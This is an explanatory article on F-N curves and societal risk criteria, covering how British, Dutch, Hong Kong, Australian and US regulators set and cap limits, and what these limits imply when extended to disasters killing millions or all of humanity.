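# Extending F-N curves and societal risk limits to events that kill millions or everyone

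## What are F-N curves and societal risk limits?

An F-N curve is a graph with a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, with each equal step multiplying the value by ten, so the same graph can show a fire that kills three people and a dam failure that kills thousands. Safety regulators draw a limit on the graph, called a criterion line, and treat a plant whose curve rises above it as too dangerous. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has a limit for major industrial sites, the Dutch authorities have one for chemical plants and fuel stations, and dam engineers in the United States and Canada use others. The people who set these limits had industrial accidents in mind. Extending the limits to pandemics, global disasters and the worst outcomes of artificial intelligence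 means deciding how rare an event must be if it could kill millions of people, or everyone.

### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills one particular person. Analysts usually calculate it for a location by multiplying the chance of an accident by the chance that the accident would kill someone standing there. Societal risk is the risk of many deaths in one event.

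Neither figure determines the other. *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook from Delft University of Technology, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 of them in the Netherlands, the expected toll is one death a century. If it sells ten million, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, although the risk to each driver is the same.

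That car kills its victims one at a time, but accidents that could kill a crowd are harder for a regulator to deal with. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) describes a supermarket near a hazardous plant, on land where a permanent resident would run a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Each shopper is there only briefly and runs a very small risk, so a limit on individual risk would allow the supermarket, even though a major accident would be a disaster because the shop is full of people. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues argue more generally in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that an individual limit alone cannot stop accidents with many deaths from happening too often.

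A limit on societal risk, in turn, can miss a high risk to a few people. If a plant has only one house nearby, an accident there can kill only a handful of neighbours, so a rule about large accidents would barely constrain the plant even if the family in that house were in great danger. Individual limits protect people in that family's position. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets these limits at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites, therefore requires decision-makers to consider individual risk and societal concerns together.

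### Building a curve from three accidents

Suppose that an imaginary plant can have three accidents. One kills 10 people and happens 5 times in 10,000 years. A worse one kills 100 people and happens twice in 10,000 years. The worst kills 1,000 people and happens once in a million years. (For events this rare, a yearly frequency and a yearly probability are almost the same number.)

F counts events with N deaths *or more*, so the analyst has to add up the three frequencies before plotting them, starting with the deadliest accident. Only that accident kills 1,000 people, so F(1,000) is 1 in a million per year, or 0.01 per 10,000 years. Two accidents kill at least 100, so F(100) is 2 + 0.01 = 2.01 per 10,000 years. All three kill at least 10, so F(10) is 7.01 per 10,000 years. The curve drops at each of these tolls and is flat between them, because no accident at this plant kills, say, 40 people.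 Past 1,000 deaths it falls to zero.

| Deaths, N | Frequency of that accident (per 10,000 years) | F(N) (per 10,000 years) | Limit of 0.01/N (per 10,000 years) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7.01 | 10 | below the limit |
| 100 | 2 | 2.01 | 1 | above the limit |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | below the limit |

The same three accidents can also be summarized by a single number, the expected deaths per year, which is the sum of each death toll multiplied by its yearly frequency. Here that is (10 × 0.0005) + (100 × 0.0002) + (1,000 × 0.000001) = 0.005 + 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.026 deaths a year. The 100-death accident accounts for more than three quarters of the total.

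Expected deaths can be calculated from the F-N curve by adding up F(N) over all N, so expected deaths = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + ... This works because an accident that kills 10 people is included in each value from F(1) to F(10), so the sum counts it ten times, once for each death. For the imaginary plant, the first ten terms come to 10 × 0.000701 = 0.00701, the next ninety to 90 × 0.000201 = 0.01809, and the last nine hundred to 900 × 0.000001 = 0.0009. The total is 0.026, as before. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* puts this geometrically, as the area under the F-N curve. That holds on ordinary axes, but engineers use logarithmic axes, where the area is hard to judge by eye.

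Expected deaths per year doesn't show how the deaths are spread across accidents. A plant that killed one person about every 38 years, and never more than one at a time, would also have about 0.026 expected deaths a year, but its F-N curve would stop at N = 1. When people choose a criterion line, they disagree about whether the two plants are equally bad.

### The criterion line

Most criterion lines have the form

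F(N) = C / N^a

where F(N) is now the highest frequency the regulator will tolerate, C is the value of the line at one death, and a sets how steeply it falls. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope -a. To draw it a regulator needs two things: the slope, and one point through which the line must pass, the anchor point. The anchor fixes C, since C equals the anchor's frequency times its number of deaths raised to the power a.

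HSE's anchor point in 2001 was an accident that kills 50 or more people, which it judged intolerable if more frequent than 1 in 5,000 per year. With a slope of -1, C is 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so the line is 0.01/N, the limit in the table above. The imaginary plant is below the limit at 10 deaths with some margin and at 1,000 deaths by a factor of ten. At 100 deaths, its frequency is twice the limit. Because the curve is flat between its steps, it first crosses the line at 50 deaths and stays above it until 100. The plant therefore fails the test, since the whole curve has to lie below the line.

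At slope -1, ten times the deaths means a tenth of the frequency. An accident exactly on the line then contributes N × C/N = C expected deaths a year whatever its size, so TU Delft calls this slope risk neutral. At slope -2, ten times the deaths means a hundredth of the frequency, and the permitted contribution becomes C/N, which shrinks as accidents grow. The Dutch line for hazardous installations has this steeper slope, with C = 0.001, so F(N) = 0.001/N². It allows 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and 100 deaths once in ten million. The imaginary plant is 70 times over this limit at 10 deaths, about 2,000 times over at 100, and 1,000 times over at 1,000.

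A slope steeper than -1 expresses scale aversion, the view that one event with many deaths is worse than the same number of deaths in separate events. The reason HSE gave in its nuclear document is only partly about the deaths, because a large accident also causes disruption, fear and lost production, and raises questions of responsibility and public accountability that scattered deaths do not. HSE wrote that one could in principle put a price on all of this and weigh it against the benefits of the plant. No agreed method for doing so existed, so HSE counted deaths and asked officials to bear the rest in mind. If that is right, a steep slope is partly a way to account for harms that the N axis doesn't measure.

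The textbook also gives a statistical argument for a slope of -2, taken from a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences. The committee proposed a national limit on expected deaths plus three times the standard deviation of the yearly death toll, which measures how much the toll varies around its average. For rare, large accidents, the standard deviation is much larger than the average. If an accident kills N people with a small yearly probability p at each of 1,000 independent sites, the national standard deviation is close to N × √(1,000p). Limiting this quantity limits N²p, so p has to fall as 1/N². With a national limit of three deaths a year, which the committee's formula gives for a highly involuntary risk, C is 0.001, the number in the Dutch rule. This match depends on a choice of inputs that reproduces a line the government already used, so it is better read as a way of making sense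 of the rule than as independent evidence for it.

### The zones above and below the line

A plant below the criterion line may still have to reduce its risk, because the British scheme divides risks into three zones. Above the line, a risk is intolerable, and the operator must reduce it or, barring exceptional reasons, stop. Risks far below the line are broadly acceptable, and regulators do not usually ask for further reductions. In between, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. What counts as "grossly" is a matter of judgement. HSE treats it as a multiplier on the value of the safety benefit, larger where the risk is larger, and notes that the courts have never given a figure for it. HSE also distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk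 for the sake of some benefit, and expect somebody to keep it under review and reduce it where possible.

HSE puts the top of the broadly acceptable zone for individual risk at a 1 in a million chance of death per year. A British government committee on the transport of dangerous substances drew a second line on the F-N graph, parallel to the first but with frequencies 1,000 times lower, and called the risks beneath it negligible. If the imaginary plant faced the lines 0.01/N and 0.00001/N, its operator would first have to reduce the frequency of the 100-death accident to just under once in 10,000 years. The entire curve from 10 to 1,000 deaths would then lie in the ALARP zone, and the operator would still have to look for affordable ways to lower it.

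HSE describes these numbers as guidelines to interpret with common sense. Dutch local authorities may also approve a plant that exceeds the societal line, but they must justify any approval, whether or not the plant exceeds the line.

### Where the method came from

Nuclear engineers were the first to need such a graph. They could estimate how bad a reactor accident might be long before they could say how likely it was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that in 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident would cause 3,400 deaths. The US Atomic Energy Commission, after polling experts, offered a frequency of around one in a million per reactor-year but admitted that nobody knew the true figure. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed that regulators look at a whole spectrum of accidents, each with its own frequency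 and consequence, and he drew a limit across them. His horizontal axis showed the amount of radioactive iodine released instead of deaths. He believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the curve downward to require the largest releases to be rarer still. The method therefore included scale aversion from the beginning, but it did not add up the frequencies of different accidents. As a later letter to a journal, *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation*, explains, Farmer applied his limit to one accident sequence at a time and assumed that only a few would come near it. An analyst could therefore split the imaginary plant's 100-death accident into ten variants, each with a tenth of the frequency, and every one of them would pass. The cumulative F prevents this by adding the variants' frequencies back together.

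Curves plotting frequency against number of deaths reached a wide audience with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), begun under its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, and directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study plotted the estimated frequency of deaths from 100 reactors beside the frequencies for other hazards, including dam failures, air crashes, earthquakes and meteors, on an axis that ran from 10 deaths to a million. Critics attacked the estimates, but the format remained in use. The study set no limit, and its staff wrote that a broader segment of society should judge what level of risk is acceptable.

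Limits on deaths came out of disputes about chemicals and liquefied gas in the late 1970s. In 1978 HSE published a study of the danger to people living around the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the study, and after improvements to the sites ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE based its anchor point on that decision, but it has not always used the same number. The 1992 revision of the nuclear document describes a line of slope -1 through 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year. The 2001 document also cites Canvey Island, but uses 50 deaths at the same frequency. If both lines have slope -1, the later one is ten times stricter at every death toll.

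In the Netherlands, where factories and homes stand close together, the arguments were about gas tankers in Rotterdam harbour, filling stations for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and new chemical industry at Eemshaven, in the province of Groningen. Groningen drew up its own F-N criteria in the same years. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history of the period, describes a risk study of the industrial area around Rotterdam, which followed the one at Canvey Island, and then a national LPG study that calculated expected deaths, individual risk and the risk to groups together. According to Jonkman and colleagues, the Dutch line of 0.001/N² began as a rule for LPG filling stations, and the government later extended it to all major hazard sites.

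These regulators had in mind accidents that killed between about ten and a few thousand people. HSE anchored its criteria at 50 and 500 deaths, and the worst post-war accident in Western Europe that it cited was the overtopping of an Italian dam in 1963, which killed more than 2,000. Beyond that range, national limit lines end in different ways. Even within it, HSE was cautious about applying its criteria to other hazards. It wrote in 2001 that they apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

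## Where do existing limits stop, and why?

Hong Kong's limit for hazardous plants and a US guideline for federal dams both pass through 1,000 deaths at a frequency of one in a million per year, but they differ for larger death tolls. The Hong Kong line drops vertically at 1,000 deaths to one in a billion per year, so an accident that would kill 1,100 people has to be about a thousand times rarer than one that would kill 900. The US line becomes flat, so the guideline frequency stays at one in a million per year whether a dam failure could kill 2,000 people or 200,000.

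Hong Kong's limit line drops vertically at a cut-off, while the American line flattens at a frequency floor. Other regulators either specify a single point and leave readers to draw the rest of the line, or define a region where officials decide case by case. Much of the difference depends on whether the regulator can move the hazard away from people.

### Hong Kong's vertical cut-off

Hong Kong keeps liquefied petroleum gas, petrol and explosives near where people live, and its waterworks store chlorine to disinfect drinking water. Planners refer new housing and workplaces to a government committee if they fall within a set zone around a hazardous plant, and the largest of these zones has a radius of one kilometre. *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (Hung and Lee, 2020), from the city's Environmental Protection Department, gives a population density of 6,880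 people per square kilometre in 2019, with buildings on only about a quarter of the land. If nearly everyone lives on that quarter, a circle there with a one-kilometre radius holds about 86,000 people on average. A gas cloud over a small part of such a zone could kill more than 1,000 people.

The government published interim guidelines in 1990. They divided the F-N graph into an acceptable and an unacceptable region, and they already required accidents with 1,000 deaths to be no more frequent than one in a billion per year. They covered only new plants, extensions of old ones, and new buildings near existing plants. The present version, from 1993, also covers existing plants. It keeps this cut-off and adds an ALARP region between two sloping lines. The upper line is 0.001/N, so it reaches one in a million per year at 1,000 deaths, where the limit drops to one in a billion.

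Hung and Lee attribute the cut-off to the city's density. The government wanted to avoid any disaster with more than 1,000 deaths, and the cut-off keeps hazardous plants out of crowded districts and new housing away from the plants. It makes more sense as a planning rule than as a measure of harm, since the allowed frequency drops a thousandfold at 1,000 deaths, but 1,100 deaths are not a thousand times worse than 900. An operator will struggle to make a large chlorine release a thousand times rarer with better valves, but may be able to bring the death toll below 1,000 by storing less chlorine or moving it elsewhere. In practice, the cut-off limits how many people may be within reach of an accident.

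The vertical line must end at some frequency above zero, because no operator can show that a disaster will never happen. Hong Kong's government treats events rarer than one in a billion per year as, in Hung and Lee's words, "effectively non-credible". For a plant that runs for 50 years, that is a one in 20 million chance over its lifetime. Analysts use the same threshold to decide which scenarios to leave out of a study, and since a 2006 court ruling they have had to assess every scenario more frequent than that, however unlikely it seems. They must also check the combined frequency of the scenarios they leave out, so that nobody can hide a risk by splitting it into many rarer variants, as Farmer's limit allowed.

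Hung and Lee report that every hazardous installation in the city has complied with the guidelines, including the limit of one in a billion, since 2000, but the record they give is for individual risk. In 1987, these plants exposed about 83,000 people to a risk of death above the city's individual limit of 1 in 100,000 per year. The number fell to about 1,500 by 1995, rose to 8,000 near the end of the decade as a growing population used more chlorinated water, and reached zero in 2000. These figures do not show how much the cut-off contributed.

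The measures behind the improvement do show how an operator can satisfy such a rule. Waterworks installed equipment to absorb escaping chlorine. The government closed an explosives depot on Stonecutters Island, near the urban area, and in 1997 opened another in caverns beside a bay with no land access. It also plans to have waterworks make chlorine on site as needed, so that there is no store to leak. Hong Kong could insist on a strict limit partly because it could relocate or replace much of what the limit covered. Even so, the guidelines allowed exceptions if senior officials approved them.

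### The same city's rule for landslides

Hong Kong also has steep natural hillsides above housing, and the limits proposed for these end at a different number of deaths. In the Geotechnical Engineering Office's *Landslides and Boulder Falls from Natural Terrain* (1998), consultants from ERM-Hong Kong used the 1993 rules for plants as a benchmark and proposed two versions of an F-N limit, both extending to 5,000 deaths. Between 1,000 and 5,000 deaths, where the plant rules have only the cut-off, the landslide charts have an "intense scrutiny region". The preferred version has an unacceptable region and an ALARP region, and the alternative adds a broadly acceptable region at the bottom.

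A chlorine release that could kill 2,000 people must have a frequency below one in a billion per year. If the sloping line for plants continued to 2,000 deaths, it would allow one in two million, which is 500 times higher. For a landslide that could kill as many people, officials examine the case closely instead of rejecting the risk at once.

Two thousand deaths from a landslide are as bad as two thousand from a gas leak at a waterworks, so the limits probably differ because the government has different options for each hazard. It can refuse a licence for a gas store, but the hillsides and many of the flats below them already exist. A vertical cut-off for landslides would oblige the government to clear whole neighbourhoods or to stabilise slopes to a standard that no engineer could demonstrate.

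The 1998 criteria were meant for trial use, and the Geotechnical Engineering Office planned to finalise them after applying them to real sites. Its *Landslide Risk Management and the Role of Quantitative Risk Assessment Techniques* (2025) still labels both charts interim and repeats the intention to finalise them once there is enough experience. It also says that choosing such criteria is a social and political matter as well as a scientific one. Single landslides that kill thousands are so rare that experience with the top end of the charts may never accumulate.

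### Britain's single point

Britain's limit has no upper end because in 2001 HSE published only an anchor point, at 50 deaths, and referred readers to another document for ways to extrapolate it to other death tolls. Extending a line from that point at slope -1 gives a limit of one in a million per year for 10,000 deaths, a figure HSE neither endorsed nor ruled out.

The point applies only to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls on a site, a pipeline across the country, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE intended it mainly for cases with some choice about accepting the hazard, such as whether a chemical works should keep operating beside a housing estate. HSE also noted that some of its criteria for accidents with many deaths were under review at the time.

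For new housing near an existing plant, HSE started with individual risk. It advised against most significant developments where a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million per year, and raised no safety objection below 1 in a million. It looked more closely at cases in between and considered how many people would live there. HSE reasoned that refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making an existing plant safer or moving the people who already live beside it.

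HSE gave a more general reason for caution. Adding up or comparing risks that worry society may require weights for a child's death compared with an elderly person's, death from a dreaded cause such as cancer, or irreversible effects on future generations. HSE found no generally agreed values for such weights. It avoids the problem by keeping its anchor point close to the case it came from, Canvey Island. The point gives less support to limits for accidents that differ more from that case in kind or size.

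### The Dutch line for plants, and Dutch floods

The Dutch line for plants, 0.001/N², falls steeply enough to reach one in a billion per year at 1,000 deaths without a vertical drop. A 2004 government decree expressed it as three points, at 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. The formula can be continued past 1,000, but a further point would have had little use. Hung and Lee note that the Netherlands, like Hong Kong, has a cut-off frequency of one in a billion per year, below which analysts may disregard events. At 10,000 deaths the formula gives one in 100 billion, a hundred times lower than the cut-off.

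Dutch officials call the line an orientation value, and local authorities could exceed it if they justified the decision, so even its last point was guidance. The Environment and Planning Act, which replaced the decree in January 2024, puts more weight on mapped areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud from a site could endanger people indoors.

Floods are a harder test for the Dutch approach because they can kill many more people than a chemical plant accident. The North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, and the low-lying west of the country is far more populous now. The flood committee's formula gives a limit with a slope of -2 and no maximum death toll. If the formula is applied to a single possible flood instead of 1,000 sites, with the same limit for a highly involuntary risk, the yearly probability of a flood that kills N people can be at most about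 1/N². A flood with 1,000 deaths could then happen at most about once in a million years, and one with 10,000 deaths about once in 100 million.

No dike comes near that standard. For many years, the strictest Dutch requirement for sea defences was that they withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. To reach the committee's figure, the government would have had to treat floods as less involuntary than the committee's strictest category, or spend on dikes without regard to cost. Instead, since 2017 the law has set a maximum probability of failure for each stretch of dike. These standards are based on a limit on individual risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, and are stricter where a flood could kill large groups of people or do great economic damage. The policy therefore takes account of the concern that Jonkman and colleagues raised about relying on individual risk alone, but the law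 has no F-N line that a flood with 10,000 deaths would have to meet.

### Dams and the frequency floor

Regulators have thought more about very high death tolls from dams than from any other source. When the Banqiao dam and others in the Chinese province of Henan failed in 1975, the water drowned tens of thousands of people, and estimates that include the famine and disease that followed exceed 150,000. Regulators have had to consider such tolls because many countries already have large dams above cities, and closing one would deprive the city of its water supply, electricity or flood protection.

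The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), whose guidelines other countries have copied, was the first to flatten its limit line at a floor. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), part of a manual that this US dam-owning agency shares with the US Army Corps of Engineers, describes the history. ANCOLD's 1994 guidelines set the floor for existing dams at 1 in a million per year, and its 2003 guidelines raised it to 1 in 100,000. The sloping part of the 2003 line allowed one or more deaths at 1 in 1,000 per year and ten or more at 1 in 10,000, so it met the floor at 100 deaths. For new dams and major enlargements, the whole line was ten times lower, with its floor at 1 in a million.

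ANCOLD acknowledged that the floors were "without precedent". It described them as the lowest risks that anyone could realistically assure, given what engineers knew about dams and how to estimate their risks. For existing dams, it also argued that many had been built with very poor technology and that some could not be made as safe as a modern dam. The owner of such a dam had to accept the floor or abandon the dam, and ANCOLD judged that the benefits of dams justified the floor.

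A floor therefore allows a failure that kills 10,000 people to be as frequent as one that kills 100. At the floor of one in 100,000 a year for existing dams, a dam that could kill 100 people contributes 0.001 expected deaths a year, and one that could kill 10,000 contributes 0.1. This is the reverse of scale aversion, because the permitted frequency does not fall as the number of people downstream grows.

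The stronger of ANCOLD's two arguments applies only to existing dams. If the only alternative is to abandon a dam that supplies a city, a regulator may reasonably tolerate a risk that would be unacceptable elsewhere. The owner of a new dam can choose another valley or not build. For new dams, that leaves the argument that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below one in a million. This is a good reason to distrust any lower calculated figure, but it does not show that one in a million is safe enough for a dam above 100,000 people. A regulator could accept this argument and still conclude that nobody should build there, which is close to what Hong Kong decided about chlorine stores.

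These numbers come from the 2003 edition. ANCOLD replaced it with a 2022 edition that takes account of newer methods of analysis and of experience with the old ones. DEECA, the department responsible for water in the Australian state of Victoria, revised its *Strategic Framework for Dam Safety Regulation* (2024) in light of the new edition.

### Deciding the worst cases one by one

The dam safety committee of New South Wales, another Australian state, was less willing to treat all high tolls alike. It kept the sloping limit as its long-term requirement but described two difficulties at high tolls, which the Bureau of Reclamation quotes. A failure with more than 1,000 deaths would be a catastrophe on an international scale, with costs so great that the federal government might have to step in. The committee also had little confidence in any estimated failure probability below 1 in 100,000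 per year. The scale of such a disaster is a reason for a stricter limit at high tolls, but the committee's low confidence in the estimates is a reason to doubt that anyone could tell whether a dam met it. The committee said only that it would weigh these facts very carefully.

The result was a special region in the lower right corner of the graph, for existing dams that could kill more than 1,000 people and have an estimated failure probability below one in a million per year. For a dam in this region, officials review the risks and compare the costs and benefits of ways to reduce them, instead of giving it a pass or fail.

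The Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps both adopted the corner, and in their shared manual they give reasons for rejecting two simpler limits. A vertical cut-off could force the government to decommission dams of great value to society, however unlikely they were to fail. A horizontal threshold, below which nobody had to consider further safety measures, would ignore the size of the disaster. But estimates for events rarer than about one in a million involve, in the manual's words, "extreme uncertainty", so the agencies ask for all reasonable precautions, which may mean redundant defences at an important dam and public consultation where the stakes are high.

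The Army Corps applies the same idea to levees, the embankments that keep rivers off farmland and towns. Under USACE (2019), a planning bulletin, officials closely scrutinise any levee system whose failure would kill 1,000 or more people on average and whose estimated probability of breach is one in a million per year or less, again because the methods cannot reliably estimate probabilities so low. A later bulletin, USACE (2022), made the Corps's tolerable risk guidelines the design goal for all its dams and levees, including repairs.

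A case-by-case region reflects the limits of the analysis better than a line drawn through it would, but it makes the hard decision less visible. Two dams with the same estimated risk could be judged differently because different officials reviewed them. The region also has no upper end, so an official reviewing a dam that could kill 100,000 people has the same instructions as one reviewing a dam that could kill 1,100.

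### The Bureau of Reclamation's return to a plain line

The latest American edition drops the special corner. In the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), which govern 360 dams and dikes in the western United States, the limit is a single line in three parts. It begins flat at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per year for dams that could kill up to ten people. It then slopes down at -1, along a constant 0.001 expected deaths a year. At 1,000 deaths it flattens again, at one in a million. (The chart is a close relative of an F-N graph: engineers plot each way in which the dam could fail, and a total for the dam, without adding up frequencies from the deadliest accident downwards.)

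The bureau kept the old values but wrote a new explanation of them for people with no training in the subject. It starts from the average American's chance of dying in a year from any cause, which was about 0.009 in 2019 (2.85 million deaths in a population of 328 million). A dam with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year adds little to that risk, even for someone who would certainly die if the dam failed. A one-in-a-million chance is 9,000 times smaller than the average risk of death. The bureau then argues that spending to reduce the chance of failure below one in a million brings diminishing returns. Without the flat stretch, dams already below that level would compete for money with dams that are much more likely to fail and easier to repair.

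The comparison with the average person's risk of death works well for one resident downstream, but it doesn't account for how many residents there are, so it gives the same answer for a dam above a village and a dam above a metropolis. The argument about money is better, though it depends on costs. Take a dam that could kill 100 people and has an annual failure probability of one in 100,000, and another that could kill 100,000 and has an annual failure probability of one in a million. Both lie on the guideline. The first dam contributes 0.001 expected deaths a year and the second 0.1, so halving the second dam's failure probability would save a hundred times as many lives on average as halving the first's. The bureau's order of priorities is right only if halving the second's would cost at least a hundred times as much.

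The bureau gives the example of rebuilding an entire spillway to reduce a dam's annual failure probability from two in ten million to one in ten million, and calls the cost grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a failure would kill 100 people, the rebuild would prevent one expected death every 100,000 years. If it would kill 100,000, the rebuild would prevent one every century, and the cost would be less clearly disproportionate.

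The bureau extended the ALARP principle from the old special corner to the whole chart, and it expects its engineers to recommend more safety measures as the possible death toll rises. Where the line is flat, the numerical limit therefore stops getting stricter, but engineers must still look for affordable improvements. How much more they should recommend for 100,000 deaths than for 1,000 remains a matter of judgement.

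Death toll estimates also become less reliable at this end of the chart. The bureau's usual method uses about 60 past floods, spanning a century, to relate the share of people killed to flood severity and warning time. None of them suddenly flooded a very large city, so the bureau sometimes uses computer simulations for such cases.

### The open-ended top class

National risk registers cover pandemics and other disasters larger than any dam failure, but they do not settle where a limit should end. Governments use them to rank threats and plan for emergencies. Britain's National Risk Register scores deaths in five classes, the highest of which is for more than 1,000. A flood that killed 1,500 people and a pandemic that killed several hundred thousand would therefore get the same score for deaths. The register also sets no frequency above which a threat becomes intolerable, which is understandable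 because a pandemic is not an activity that regulators license.

| Regime | Last death toll covered | What happens beyond it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, hazardous plants (1993) | 1,000 | Vertical cut-off down to one in a billion per year | Avoid major disasters in a very dense city; anything rarer is not credible |
| Hong Kong, natural landslides (1998, still interim) | 5,000, with intense scrutiny from 1,000 | The chart has no further criterion | Benchmarked against the plant rules and still on trial |
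| Britain, major industrial sites (2001) | 50, as a single point | Readers must extrapolate for themselves | The point comes from Canvey Island and may not suit other hazards |
| Netherlands, hazardous plants (2004 decree) | 1,000, at one in a billion per year | The formula continues, but the decree gave no further point | None stated; analysts may ignore anything rarer |
| Netherlands, floods (2017) | No F-N limit | Stricter dike standards where large groups could die | Individual limits alone do not prevent large disasters |
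| Australia, ANCOLD dam guidelines (2003, since replaced) | 100 | Floor at one in 100,000 per year for existing dams and one in a million for new ones | Nobody can realistically assure lower risks |
| New South Wales, existing dams (2006) | 1,000 | Case-by-case review below one in a million per year | The toll would be catastrophic, but estimates this low are unreliable |
| US Army Corps, levees (2019) | 1,000 | Close scrutiny at one in a million per year or below | Methods cannot reliably estimate such low probabilities |
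| US Bureau of Reclamation, dams (2022) | 1,000 | Floor at one in a million per year, with more voluntary measures expected as the toll rises | Diminishing returns on further spending |
| Britain, National Risk Register | 1,000 | One open-ended class for all higher tolls | The register ranks threats and sets no limit |

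## What does a limit become when it is extended to a million or eight billion deaths?

The formulas behind these limits give a frequency for any number of deaths, including numbers that no regulator had in mind. The table below extends each limit to a million deaths and to eight billion, roughly the world's population. The frequencies are in scientific notation, where 10⁻⁶ is one in a million, 10⁻⁹ is one in a billion, and each step down in the exponent means an event is ten times rarer.

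| Rule | Limit per year at one million deaths | Limit per year at eight billion deaths | Expected deaths per year from an event that kills everyone, at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk limit of 1 in 100,000, with no societal limit | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 80,000 |
| Australian floor for existing dams (2003) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 80,000 |
| US Bureau of Reclamation floor (2022) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
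| Hong Kong cut-off for plants, as written | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
| Britain, anchor of 500 deaths (1992): 0.1/N | 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 |
| Britain, anchor of 50 deaths (2001): 0.01/N | 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Hong Kong upper sloping line, continued: 0.001/N | 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.001 |
| Netherlands, plants: 0.001/N² | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |

For an event that kills everyone, the extended limits range from one in 100,000 per year to about one in 10²³ per year, a difference of nearly 18 orders of magnitude.

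The loosest limits come from relying on individual risk. If an event kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance of the event. A rule that caps each resident's risk at 1 in 100,000 per year therefore allows a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of human extinction, or about 1 in 1,000 over a century. HSE's individual limit for members of the public would allow a yearly chance ten times as high.

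At the strict end, the Dutch formula allows extinction once in about 6 × 10²² years, several trillion times the age of the universe. Even the British line of 2001 allows it only once in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe.

If Hong Kong's planners had continued their sloping line past 1,000 deaths, it would have reached one in a billion per year at a million deaths. The rules instead use that frequency as a cut-off, which is stricter than the continued line for accidents that kill between 1,000 and a million people and laxer for those that kill more. An accident that could kill everyone with a frequency of 10⁻¹⁰ per year would be 800 times over the continued line, but the rules would let an analyst leave it out of the study as not credible.

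### How the gap between the lines grows

Regulators already disagree about accidents of ordinary size. *Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007), a guide to practice in the oil, gas and chemical industries, reports that some levels of individual risk are generally accepted around the world as intolerable, but that criteria for societal risk vary widely. Extending the lines magnifies that variation. Dividing the British formula by the Dutch one gives 10N, where N is the number of deaths, so the frequency allowed by the British limit is 1,000 times the Dutch one at 100 deaths, ten million times at a million deaths, and 80 billion times at eight billion.

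The slopes also differ in how much total harm they allow. A hazard that could kill a million people could usually also kill a thousand or ten thousand, so a useful test case is a hazard whose F-N curve follows the criterion line along its whole length. Its expected deaths per year are the sum F(1) + F(2) + F(3) and so on. At slope -1, the terms between any large N and 10N add up to about C × ln 10, or 2.3 times C, whereas a single accident exactly on the line contributes only C. With the British value of C, each tenfold step adds about 0.023 expected deaths a year, whether it runs from 100 to 1,000 deaths or from 100 million to a billion. A curve that follows the line up to 1,000 deaths has a total of 0.075 expected deaths a year, and one that continues to eight billion has 0.234, about three times as much.

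At slope -2, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... converges to about 1.645, so a hazard that follows the Dutch line cannot exceed 0.00164 expected deaths a year. The first ten terms account for 94% of that total. Extending the Dutch line from 1,000 deaths to eight billion adds one expected death every million years.

A floor has the opposite effect. Extending the flat line in the American dam guideline to eight billion deaths adds about 8,000 expected deaths a year, nine tenths of them from the last tenfold step, between 800 million and eight billion. A limit with a floor at this scale therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the largest disaster it includes.

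The choice of slope is a moderate adjustment for scale aversion in an accident with 100 deaths, but when the limit is extended to the whole human population, it determines whether the risk of extinction makes up nearly all of the permitted harm or almost none of it. The regulators who chose these slopes had no reason to consider this effect.

### What the limit applies to

The table applies the limit to the whole world as if it were one plant. HSE's anchor point applies to a single industrial activity, and a country can have hundreds of these, each with its own allowance. Separate allowances are reasonable for chemical works, because the people who live near one plant are usually out of reach of the others, but they are much less reasonable for a hazard that could kill people anywhere. If 10,000 laboratories could each cause an accident with a million deaths, and each kept exactly to the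 British line at 10⁻⁸ per year, the worldwide frequency of such accidents would be one in 10,000 per year. To hold the worldwide total to 10⁻⁸, each laboratory would have to keep below 10⁻¹². Someone would also have to divide up the allowance and lower every laboratory's share when a new one opened.

The same choice changes the Dutch flood committee's limit by a factor of 1,000. Its formula gives a limit of 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ per year at eight billion deaths when applied to a single hazard instead of 1,000 sites.

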